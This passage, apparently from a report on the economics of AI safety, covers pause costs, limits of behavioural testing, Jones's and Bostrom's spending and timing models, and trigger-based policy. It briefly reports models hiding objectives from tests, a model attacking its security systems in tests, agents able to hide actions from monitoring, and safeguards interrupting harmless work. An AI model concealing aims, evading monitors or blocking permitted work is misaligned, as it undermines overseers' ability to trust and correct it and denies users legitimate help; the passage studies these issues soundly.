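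Two other cases are less well documented. On 29 September, Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Indian Express reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its public share offering disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model over security concerns, though the company had said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

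OpenAI did not say how much its summer interruptions cost. In August, it wrote only that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who told the magazine that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. That estimate excludes the engineering work and the cost of the pause.

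Developers must book much of their computing capacity years in advance, so they would pay for it even if a pause left it idle. At the rate of spending shown in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, two weeks of completely idle computing would waste about $690 million. A real pause would waste much less, because the company could use most of the machines for something else. At OpenAI, customer services and some research continued throughout the August pause.

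Lost sales are harder to limit. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than three months earlier. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two weeks without training delayed all later revenue by two weeks. If revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, it would be about 5.5 per cent lower than without the pause, or about $0.9 billion a quarter at the current level. With growth of 10 per cent a quarter, the loss would be about $0.2 billion. The same pause therefore costs a company more when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when the pause is most likely to prevent harm.

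Much of this would be a loss to the company rather than to society, because customers could buy from a rival. That loss explains why companies hesitate to pause alone. Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

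These pauses were short, but others could last longer than two weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The length of the delay therefore depended on how hard the safety problems were to solve. The companies also chose when to stop and resume. A pause imposed by law could last much longer, especially if officials had to agree that it was safe to continue.

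Some of the work done during a pause is useful however AI develops. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), this exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on, and attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them. Side benefits like this could offset the assurance programme's cost if AI develops slowly.

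### Forgone benefits

Safeguards can also stop people from doing legitimate work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to interfere more at first than it ultimately intended. It also initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, so other security teams had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find flaws before attackers did.

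OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not include the share of legitimate requests that Astra refused or interrupted, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from refusing more requests of every kind.

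It may be possible to estimate the cost of a temporary filter, because a developer can measure the interruptions it causes and loosen it if there are too many. The cost of broad limits on development has no known maximum, because nobody can count the innovations they prevent.

### What the spending buys

A measure with a limited cost is attractive only if it works. Most AI assurance today is behavioural, meaning evaluators give a model tasks and observe what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

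Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden dangerous objective, and that a harmless model always passes their test. If a dangerous model would fail the test nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 1 per cent. If it would fail only half the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If it always recognises the test and behaves well, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many times the evaluators repeat the test. Behavioural testing can therefore be informative, but its value depends on how well models can conceal their aims, which the tests may not reveal.

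OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but less so if Astra was better at recognising a test.

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, comparing the access needed to check each one's safety claims with the access that independent evaluators normally get. In the seven they discuss most closely, evaluators could not check every claim. They judged that current tools cannot close the gap for California's SB 53, and that better access could partly close the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on the most powerful models. These ratings involve judgement about how much access evaluators should normally expect.

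They do accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing bias, robustness or a particular ability, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to solve the problem alone. In one of the more promising results they cite, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, even these detectors would raise about ten false alarms for each deception they caught. Independent evaluators also rarely have the access needed to use them.

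The second and third audit levels would provide some of that access, so better evidence will probably cost more than the cheapest audits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that an outside pilot review with unusual access had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

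Companies' written commitments are weak as well. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

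These scores measure promises, not behaviour. OpenAI did pause in 2026, even though many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing. The scoring also depends on a standard that members of the same organisation, SaferAI, helped write. Still, vague promises make both safety and costs harder to predict. If a framework does not specify what would start a pause or what evidence would end it, nobody can estimate how long it might last.

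### Which costs a decision-maker can treat as bounded

A funder who pays for evaluation, audits or a testing laboratory can treat the budget as the maximum cost, provided that the work does not restrict anyone else. A company can cap its computing overhead if it limits both the overhead percentage and the amount of computing it monitors. Delay has a known limit only if someone fixes its length in advance, and this limits the time lost but not the value of that time. The losses from forgone innovation have no reliable limit.

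The assurance programme's cost of 5 therefore applies to a programme that produces evidence but cannot stop a release. If its evaluators could stop one, its cost would also include the resulting delays. Most delays would occur in the fast branch, where evaluators are most likely to find something dangerous, but false alarms could cause some in the slow branch too. In the fast branch, delays could cost up to 35 units before the programme did worse than doing nothing, assuming it still removed the same 40 units of harm. In the slow branch, any delay would add to the loss without improving safety, so people who expect slow progress have the most reason to ask what would allow evaluators to stop a release and how quickly a developer could overturn a false alarm.

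## How much should be spent on safety, and how should it be divided over time?

A government or charitable funder that has found worthwhile safety measures still has to set a total budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much of national income would be worth spending to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He started from the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they write safety rules. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

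At the same rate, the value of avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

American gross domestic product (GDP) is about $85,000 per person, so people would give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 6 per cent of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

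The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If a programme removed only a tenth of it, people should pay at most $10,000 each. The right budget therefore also depends on how much of the risk the spending removes.

### Jones's model of spending

The model has one representative person with income y, who spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After a period of T years there is a single chance, δ(x), that AI causes extinction, and more spending makes it smaller. A survivor receives the value of the rest of their life, V, which the factor β discounts because it lies in the future. The person chooses x to maximise

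u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the benefit from consumption. At the best level of spending,

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

The left side is the benefit lost by consuming slightly less, and the right side is the benefit gained from a slightly better chance of survival. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c).

Here η is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term is the value of remaining life divided by annual consumption, which is about 180 for a value of $10 million and the American average consumption of $56,000. Jones takes 0.01 as a low guess for η and 1 per cent for the risk, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

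For a fuller answer, he assumes that spending reduces the risk along the curve

δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ + φe^(−αx)).

Without safety spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of that risk, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if a country spent one year's GDP on safety.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
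|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, which gives no weight to future generations, Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety in each of the ten years. This lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The next table changes one input at a time.

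| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year, as Jones reports it |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
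| One future population counts as well | 29.5% |

Better technology can reduce the amount worth spending on safety. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of 50 per cent, the best share of GDP to spend falls, because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing every input at random from its range. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When the risk could be as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent, and the best share was zero in 13 per cent of the runs.

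Spending is zero when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones approximates this condition as

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent, or if money could remove only a fifth as much of it, the result would be below 1.

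### What the spending estimate depends on

Jones's percentages look too high for his own assumptions. In slides from August 2025, he describes a baseline in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is $85,000 per person. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, his baseline answer, would cost about $134,000 per person for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

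The cause appears to be that the person pays the share s in each of the T years, but the equation counts the lost consumption for only one year and compares it with the value of the whole remaining life. Dividing the benefit by T corrects this. In the baseline, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero. It is also zero in every row of the table above except the last, where counting a future population makes it 2.7 per cent of GDP. It would be zero in most of the simulated cases too. Jones still concludes, in the abstract of the published chapter, that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

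With the correction and the other baseline inputs, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3 per cent if the risk is 5 per cent, and 15.8 per cent if the risk is 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, doubts that such answers are reliable. He lists framing, overconfidence and the tendency to overstate small probabilities, and quotes critics who say that the survey's questions assumed a pessimistic view of AI.

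The effect of the first dollars matters as much as the size of the risk. Jones says that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, is straightforward to justify. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a single payment of $100 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 1 in 34,000. The baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 1 in 87,000. A well-chosen programme could easily do better, since the curve describes a whole economy's spending and nobody has measured its first section, but a bad choice could have no effect or even increase the risk. A reader commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that many people who try to reduce AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

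Lashkari also questions the low guess for effectiveness. If a 1 per cent increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.01 per cent, a 1 per cent risk justifies spending roughly $1,000 per person, compared with almost $14,000 (16 per cent of $86,000) under the full baseline. He adds that many proposals for reducing risk would also slow AI development, so a planner may not be able to choose the safety budget separately from the pace of AI. For comparison, he puts American spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent.

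In a second NBER discussion, *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) asked what governments spend to avoid a planetary disaster. She puts American spending on asteroid defence at less than $2 billion from 2015 to 2024, and guesses that it reduced the chance of losing the country's population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Even at a deliberately high cost of $3 billion, that implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority.

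Chevalier suggests that people may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the cost to others because protection from an asteroid benefits everyone. Both problems could be worse for AI, where the probability is disputed and a country that ignores the risk may gain economically. Her comparison suggests that governments are unlikely to spend several per cent of GDP merely because a calculation supports it, though it doesn't show that $0.75 million is the right value to use.

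### When delay also costs lives

Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks when to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks it could cure disease and ageing if it were safe. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting for better safety would mean deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, even if nothing goes wrong. He compares the decision to one about risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

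Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model they have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone. Compared with never launching, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The size of the medical benefit explains most of this. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

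The choice is less extreme when people can wait. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for expected life implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table gives the resulting delays.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
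|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| *Risk at which waiting should stop* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1%* |

When safety progress is very slow, an early launch is favoured because people would die during the wait while safety improved little. When progress is very fast, the delay is also short because the work is soon done. Delays are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

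In this model, better safety research shortens the wait before launch and lowers the risk at launch. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, raising the annual reduction in risk from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the wait from 9.4 to 3.9 years and the risk at launch from 19 to 3.4 per cent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's values and wants superintelligence soon therefore has a strong reason to fund safety work.

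Other assumptions change the delay:

- **Discounting.** Giving less weight to later years makes centuries of extra life less valuable and usually favours waiting. At 3 per cent a year, a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies a delay of 2.6 years instead of 8 months.
- **Quality of life.** If life after a successful launch would be much better, people should launch sooner. Beyond a certain point, making it better still has little effect.
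- **Risk aversion.** People who value their next ten years more than ten extra years in the distant future should wait longer.
- **Medical progress.** If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting would cost fewer lives.
- **Priority for the worst off.** People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours speed.

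In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects safety work to advance fastest just after AI developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study it directly. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full release. He does not treat this as a policy recommendation, because a real pause could come too early, move development to less careful countries or become permanent. In an introduction to the paper's online version, he recommends "not fixating too much" on the specific numbers.

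Critics mainly object that Bostrom leaves out people who do not yet exist. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. On the LessWrong forum, one reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* complained that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse that view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out as part of a broader moral position.

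Taking the objection into account makes the best delay much longer. Suppose survival also secures one future population as large as today's, whose members each count for 1,400 years of life, and nothing else threatens that population during the wait. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 17. Counting many future generations would lengthen it much further.

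Other readers noted that the model leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Including them would also favour more caution. Bostrom's model is most useful for showing that delay does harm, which Jones leaves out, and that this harm must be weighed against how much safer each year of waiting makes the launch.

### Why early work may be worth more

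Neither model covers a funder who does not know when AI will arrive. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that such a funder should give early arrival more attention than its probability alone would suggest, because only people working now can prepare for it. If AI arrives in several decades, many others will have time to contribute, and the world will probably be richer and take the problem more seriously.

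Extra work usually has diminishing returns. When nobody knows within several powers of ten how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one more researcher helps ten times as much when added to 10 as when added to 100.

He compares an extra unit of work on "soon" scenarios, in which AI arrives within 20 years, with one on "later" scenarios, in which it arrives in the following 50. The ratio of their values is the product of three ratios:

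- how probable the soon scenario is compared with the later one;
- how relevant today's work is to each of them;
- how much total work the later problem will receive compared with the soon one.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, so extra work on the soon scenario was worth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much. Their individual answers varied so widely that multiplying the lowest estimates of each ratio gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153.

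That calculation assumes that work done today does not attract more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes instead that a field that is 1 per cent larger today remains 1 per cent larger as it grows. The value of extra work then depends on how much each problem has already received. The estimates suggested that the soon problem had received a third as much work as the later one, so the ratio of the value of soon-focused work to that of later-focused work became 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. Later-focused work was then about one and a half times as valuable.

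Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models, and that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude. The models also imply that direct technical work suits early arrival, while work aimed at later arrival should concentrate on attracting and training people. He suspects that researchers neglected early scenarios partly because a career spent preparing for an unlikely event will probably look wasted afterwards.

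The estimates are more than ten years old, and both the probability of early arrival and the amount of safety work have changed since. A higher probability would strengthen the case for work focused on early arrival, but each additional project of that kind is worth less if researchers have already moved towards such work.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord applies similar reasoning to present forecasts. He advises governments, academics and civil society to hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability, because the world would be least prepared then. He is less sure that AI safety specialists should do more of this, because they may already be betting on early arrival rather than hedging, and neglecting work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organisation.

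Ord considers a book that needs five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have if there were no deadline. It is the better choice if, given enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that has its effect immediately. A project that needs 12 years, which is the time to his median date of 2038, would have to do twice as much good. Work that grows by attracting other people can reach such multiples. In 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

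He also argues for discounting slow projects further, because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Logarithmic returns give a simple rule for how far to hedge. Suppose a funder divides a budget between work that helps only if AI arrives early and work that helps only if it arrives late. Early arrival has probability p. A given percentage increase in effort does k times as much good there as it would in the late case, and k is called the leverage of early work. If b is the share of the budget spent on early arrival, the funder should maximise

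pk ln(b) + (1 − p) ln(1 − b).

The best share is

b = pk/(pk + 1 − p).

If the chance of early arrival is 20 per cent and effort has equal leverage in both cases, work aimed at early arrival receives 20 per cent of the budget. If effort counts three times as much in the early case, that share rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or about 43 per cent. Work aimed at late arrival still receives more than half of the money because late arrival is four times as likely.

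The larger share is justified if "three times as much" means that success prevents three times as much harm, or that the same percentage increase in work adds three times as much to the chance of success. If it means only that each dollar buys three times as many hours of early work, the share stays at 20 per cent, because tripling the hours adds the same fixed amount, ln 3, whatever the budget. Similarly, a training scheme that triples the work available for late arrival is a good way to spend the late budget, but not a reason to enlarge it.

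A funder can take the leverage for each branch from the loss table. The assurance programme prevents 40 units of harm if progress is fast, 10 if it is moderate and none if it is slow. Suppose the funder gives these branches probabilities of 30, 20 and 50 per cent and can tailor separate projects to each. The weights are 0.3 × 40 = 12 for fast progress and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for moderate progress, so projects for the fast branch should receive 86 per cent of the money. Projects for the slow branch receive nothing, even though it is the most likely, because the programme would have no harm to prevent there.

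These shares describe everyone's spending combined. Suppose other funders have already put 10 units into early work and 70 into late work, and a new funder has 20 to give. With equal leverage, the target for early work is 20 of the 100 total units, so the new funder should give 10 to each. With triple leverage, the target is 43, so all 20 should go to early work. If the others had put 50 into early work, that would already exceed either target, and the new money should go to late work. Ord's worry about specialists is of this kind, although he says that nobody knows clearly how they currently divide their effort.

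We have assumed so far that each project helps in only one case, but much early work would still be useful if AI arrived late. If a fraction f of early spending also counts towards late preparation, the best share for early work is the previous answer divided by 1 − f, capped at 100 per cent.

| Part of early work that also helps later | Early share, equal leverage | Early share, triple leverage |
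|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 43% |
| A quarter | 27% | 57% |
| Half | 40% | 86% |
| Four-fifths or more | 100% | 100% |

The same formula can be used to divide spending over time. Suppose everything bought now remains useful later, but money saved until later would buy twice as much useful work, because of investment returns and better knowledge of the problem. A dollar spent now is then worth half as much to late preparation as a dollar saved, so f is one half. With equal leverage and a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, the funder should spend 40 per cent now and save the rest. If waiting made money only 25 per cent more effective, the funder should spend everything now. Even when early arrival is this unlikely, the gain from waiting has to be substantial to justify a large reserve.

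Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption when the difficulty of a problem is unknown, but the assumption fails if a project needs a minimum amount of money to work. If a testing laboratory is useless below a certain size, for example, the funder has to compare funding it fully with not funding it.

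## When is it better to prepare and wait for evidence?

A funder can save part of its budget, and a government can postpone a safety measure, until they know more. Postponing saves the cost of a measure that nobody needed if AI develops slowly, but if it develops quickly, the danger may arrive before the measure is ready.

Two ideas from decision theory help to compare these outcomes. The *value of information* is how much someone's expected loss falls if they learn a fact before choosing instead of after. *Option value* is how much it falls if they can choose later instead of committing now. Both depend on *lead time*, the time between choosing a measure and its taking effect, because a warning is useless if it comes too late for the measure to work.

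A government choosing between the assurance programme and doing nothing might give fast progress a 30 per cent chance and slow progress 70 per cent. Its expected loss is 23 with the programme and 30 without it. If it could first learn, at no cost, whether progress would be fast or slow, it would choose the programme only under fast progress, and its expected loss would be 0.3 × 65 = 19.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 23 − 19.5 = 3.5 units.

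The same information is worth most, about 4.4 units, to a government that puts the probability of fast progress at 12.5 per cent, where the two actions have equal expected losses. It is worth nothing to a government already certain of either outcome. If the choice is between strict limits and doing nothing, the information is worth up to 18.75 units, because adopting the limits unnecessarily would waste 30 units instead of 5. Governments therefore have more reason to wait when an unnecessary measure would waste more.

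### Building now or keeping the option open

In practice, being ready to act on a warning costs money, and warnings sometimes come too late. Suppose the government can pay 1 unit to keep the option of assurance open, for example by drafting standards and keeping a few trained staff available. If progress is fast and the warning comes in time, the government sets up a rushed programme that costs 7 and leaves harm of 60. If the warning comes too late, the full harm of 100 occurs.

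| Choice | Fast, warning in time | Fast, warning too late | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build assurance now | 65 | 65 | 5 |
| Keep the option open | 68 | 101 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Let p be the chance of fast progress, and w the chance that a warning comes in time if progress is fast. The expected loss is 5 + 60p from building now and 1 + (100 − 33w)p from keeping the option open. Building now is the better of the two when

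p > 4/(40 − 33w).

| Chance of a timely warning | Building now beats the option if p is above | The option is the best of all three choices if p is |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 57% | 3% to 57% |
| 75% | 26% | 4% to 26% |
| 50% | 17% | 6% to 17% |
| 25% | 13% | 12% to 13% |
| None | 10% | Never |

If no warning can come in time, the option wastes 1 unit, and the choice between building and doing nothing depends on the 12.5 per cent threshold, as before.

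The chance of a timely warning can matter more than the forecast. If one official puts the chance of fast AI progress at 20 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent, both should still build now if a timely warning is as likely as not, and wait if a timely warning is certain. They would learn more by studying how warnings have worked in the past than by arguing about how soon AI will advance.

False alarms also weaken the case for waiting, because they lead the government to pay for a rushed programme even when AI progress is slow. If false alarms occurred in a fifth of slow cases, and timely warnings came half the time, the threshold for building now would fall from 17 to about 12 per cent.

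Among the rules that ignore probabilities, minimax regret is very sensitive to the possibility of a late warning. If a timely warning is guaranteed, minimax regret favours the option, whose largest regret is 3, compared with 5 for building now. If a late warning is possible, however unlikely, the option's largest regret rises to 36 and minimax regret favours building now. Maximin favours building now in both cases.

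### How lead time changes the answer

A warning is timely if it leaves enough time to set up a programme before the danger arrives. Suppose that warnings come between 0 and 24 months ahead, with every interval equally likely. A programme that takes 18 months to set up will be ready in time in a quarter of cases. If preparation cuts that lead time to 12 months, the programme will be ready in half. For someone who gives fast progress a 20 per cent chance, this improvement lowers the expected loss from waiting by about 1.7 units. That would justify the 1 unit that the option costs, but building now is still better for this person than preparing and waiting.

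The lead time includes the months people spend collecting and debating evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerged in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. Legislation can be even slower. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that the United States Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

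Waiting looks better for strict limits than for assurance. Suppose the government builds the assurance programme now and imposes strict limits only after a warning, and that rushing the limits adds 2 units to their usual cost. In the two-branch case, imposing limits immediately is better only if the chance of fast progress is above a threshold. That threshold is 62.5 per cent if no timely warning can come, 75 per cent if one comes half the time, and 93 per cent if one is certain. The assurance programme also produces some of the evidence that would provide the warning. Someone can therefore consistently support assurance now and oppose strict limits now.

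### Pathways and if-then commitments

Planners call a staged plan of this kind an *adaptive pathway*. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a well-known version for decisions under deep uncertainty. The planner lists possible measures, identifies the conditions that would make each inadequate, and chooses indicators that would show those conditions approaching. The trigger for the next measure has to come early enough to leave time to put it in place. If limits took a year to impose, for instance, a government that waited for a demonstration of the dangerous ability would act too late. It would need to watch for a weaker ability that usually appears at least a year earlier. A good pathway also avoids first steps that rule out later ones and specifies what evidence would justify relaxing a measure.

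An *if-then commitment* is one step of such a plan, a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. Several AI companies have written these commitments into their safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" risk levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, all of which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability.

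A conditional rule appeals to people who disagree about timelines because they can agree on what should happen when the condition is met, even if one expects that in 2027 and another in 2050. The person who expects it later gives up little by agreeing, as long as the condition actually measures the danger.

### Which evidence should start which measure?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to match each trigger to the kind of evidence that matters for the policy. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Job losses, by contrast, depend on how widely employers use AI.

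| Policy | Evidence that should prompt action | What governments need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A demonstrated dangerous ability, judged against real obstacles to its use | Access to unreleased models and people able to test them |
| Help for workers | Job losses, wage changes and productivity shifts | Money for unemployment insurance, retraining places and portable benefits |
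| Research, computing infrastructure and training | None, because this work should continue whatever the forecast | Steady funding |

Legislation to help workers could take years, so only the payments can wait for the evidence. Sarma and colleagues add that gradual adjustment relies on disruption being gradual. If AI suddenly replaced a large share of office work, retraining might fail because there would be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

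Their RAND report gives two examples of concrete triggers that should lead planners to reconsider any assumption of long timelines: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. But in a later chapter they warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations, reached the top of tests meant to last for years and gained huge numbers of users, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying a threshold in advance and partly to disputes over what it means once AI crosses it.

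Their second trigger shows the problem. According to Winter and Bullock, engineers at some leading companies report that AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Someone who measures automation by lines of code could say that AI has passed 50 per cent. However, the RAND report describes humans as still directing research strategy and proposing new hypotheses, so someone who measures it by decisions could say that AI is far below 50 per cent. Unless the agreement specifies the measure, each side can claim that the evidence supports its existing view.

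Benchmark scores are more precise but can become unreliable. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, compared with roughly 90 per cent for human experts. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. A developer would also have an incentive to keep its score just below any threshold that triggered restrictions. Private tests that an independent body changes regularly would reduce both problems.

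The RAND advice is easier to reconcile if a trigger requires officials to complete a review by a fixed date, instead of committing them to a fixed response. This leaves them room for judgement, but the review takes time and can end in inaction. Automatic triggers suit responses that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as additional testing. An expensive restriction probably needs a review, and therefore an earlier trigger to allow time for it.

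### Building capacity before regulating heavily

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a general strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the institutions, information and legal powers to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that its abilities and risks are very uncertain, that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

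The proposed measures include:

- reports to government and public disclosures by leading AI companies, followed by independent audits;
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a law;
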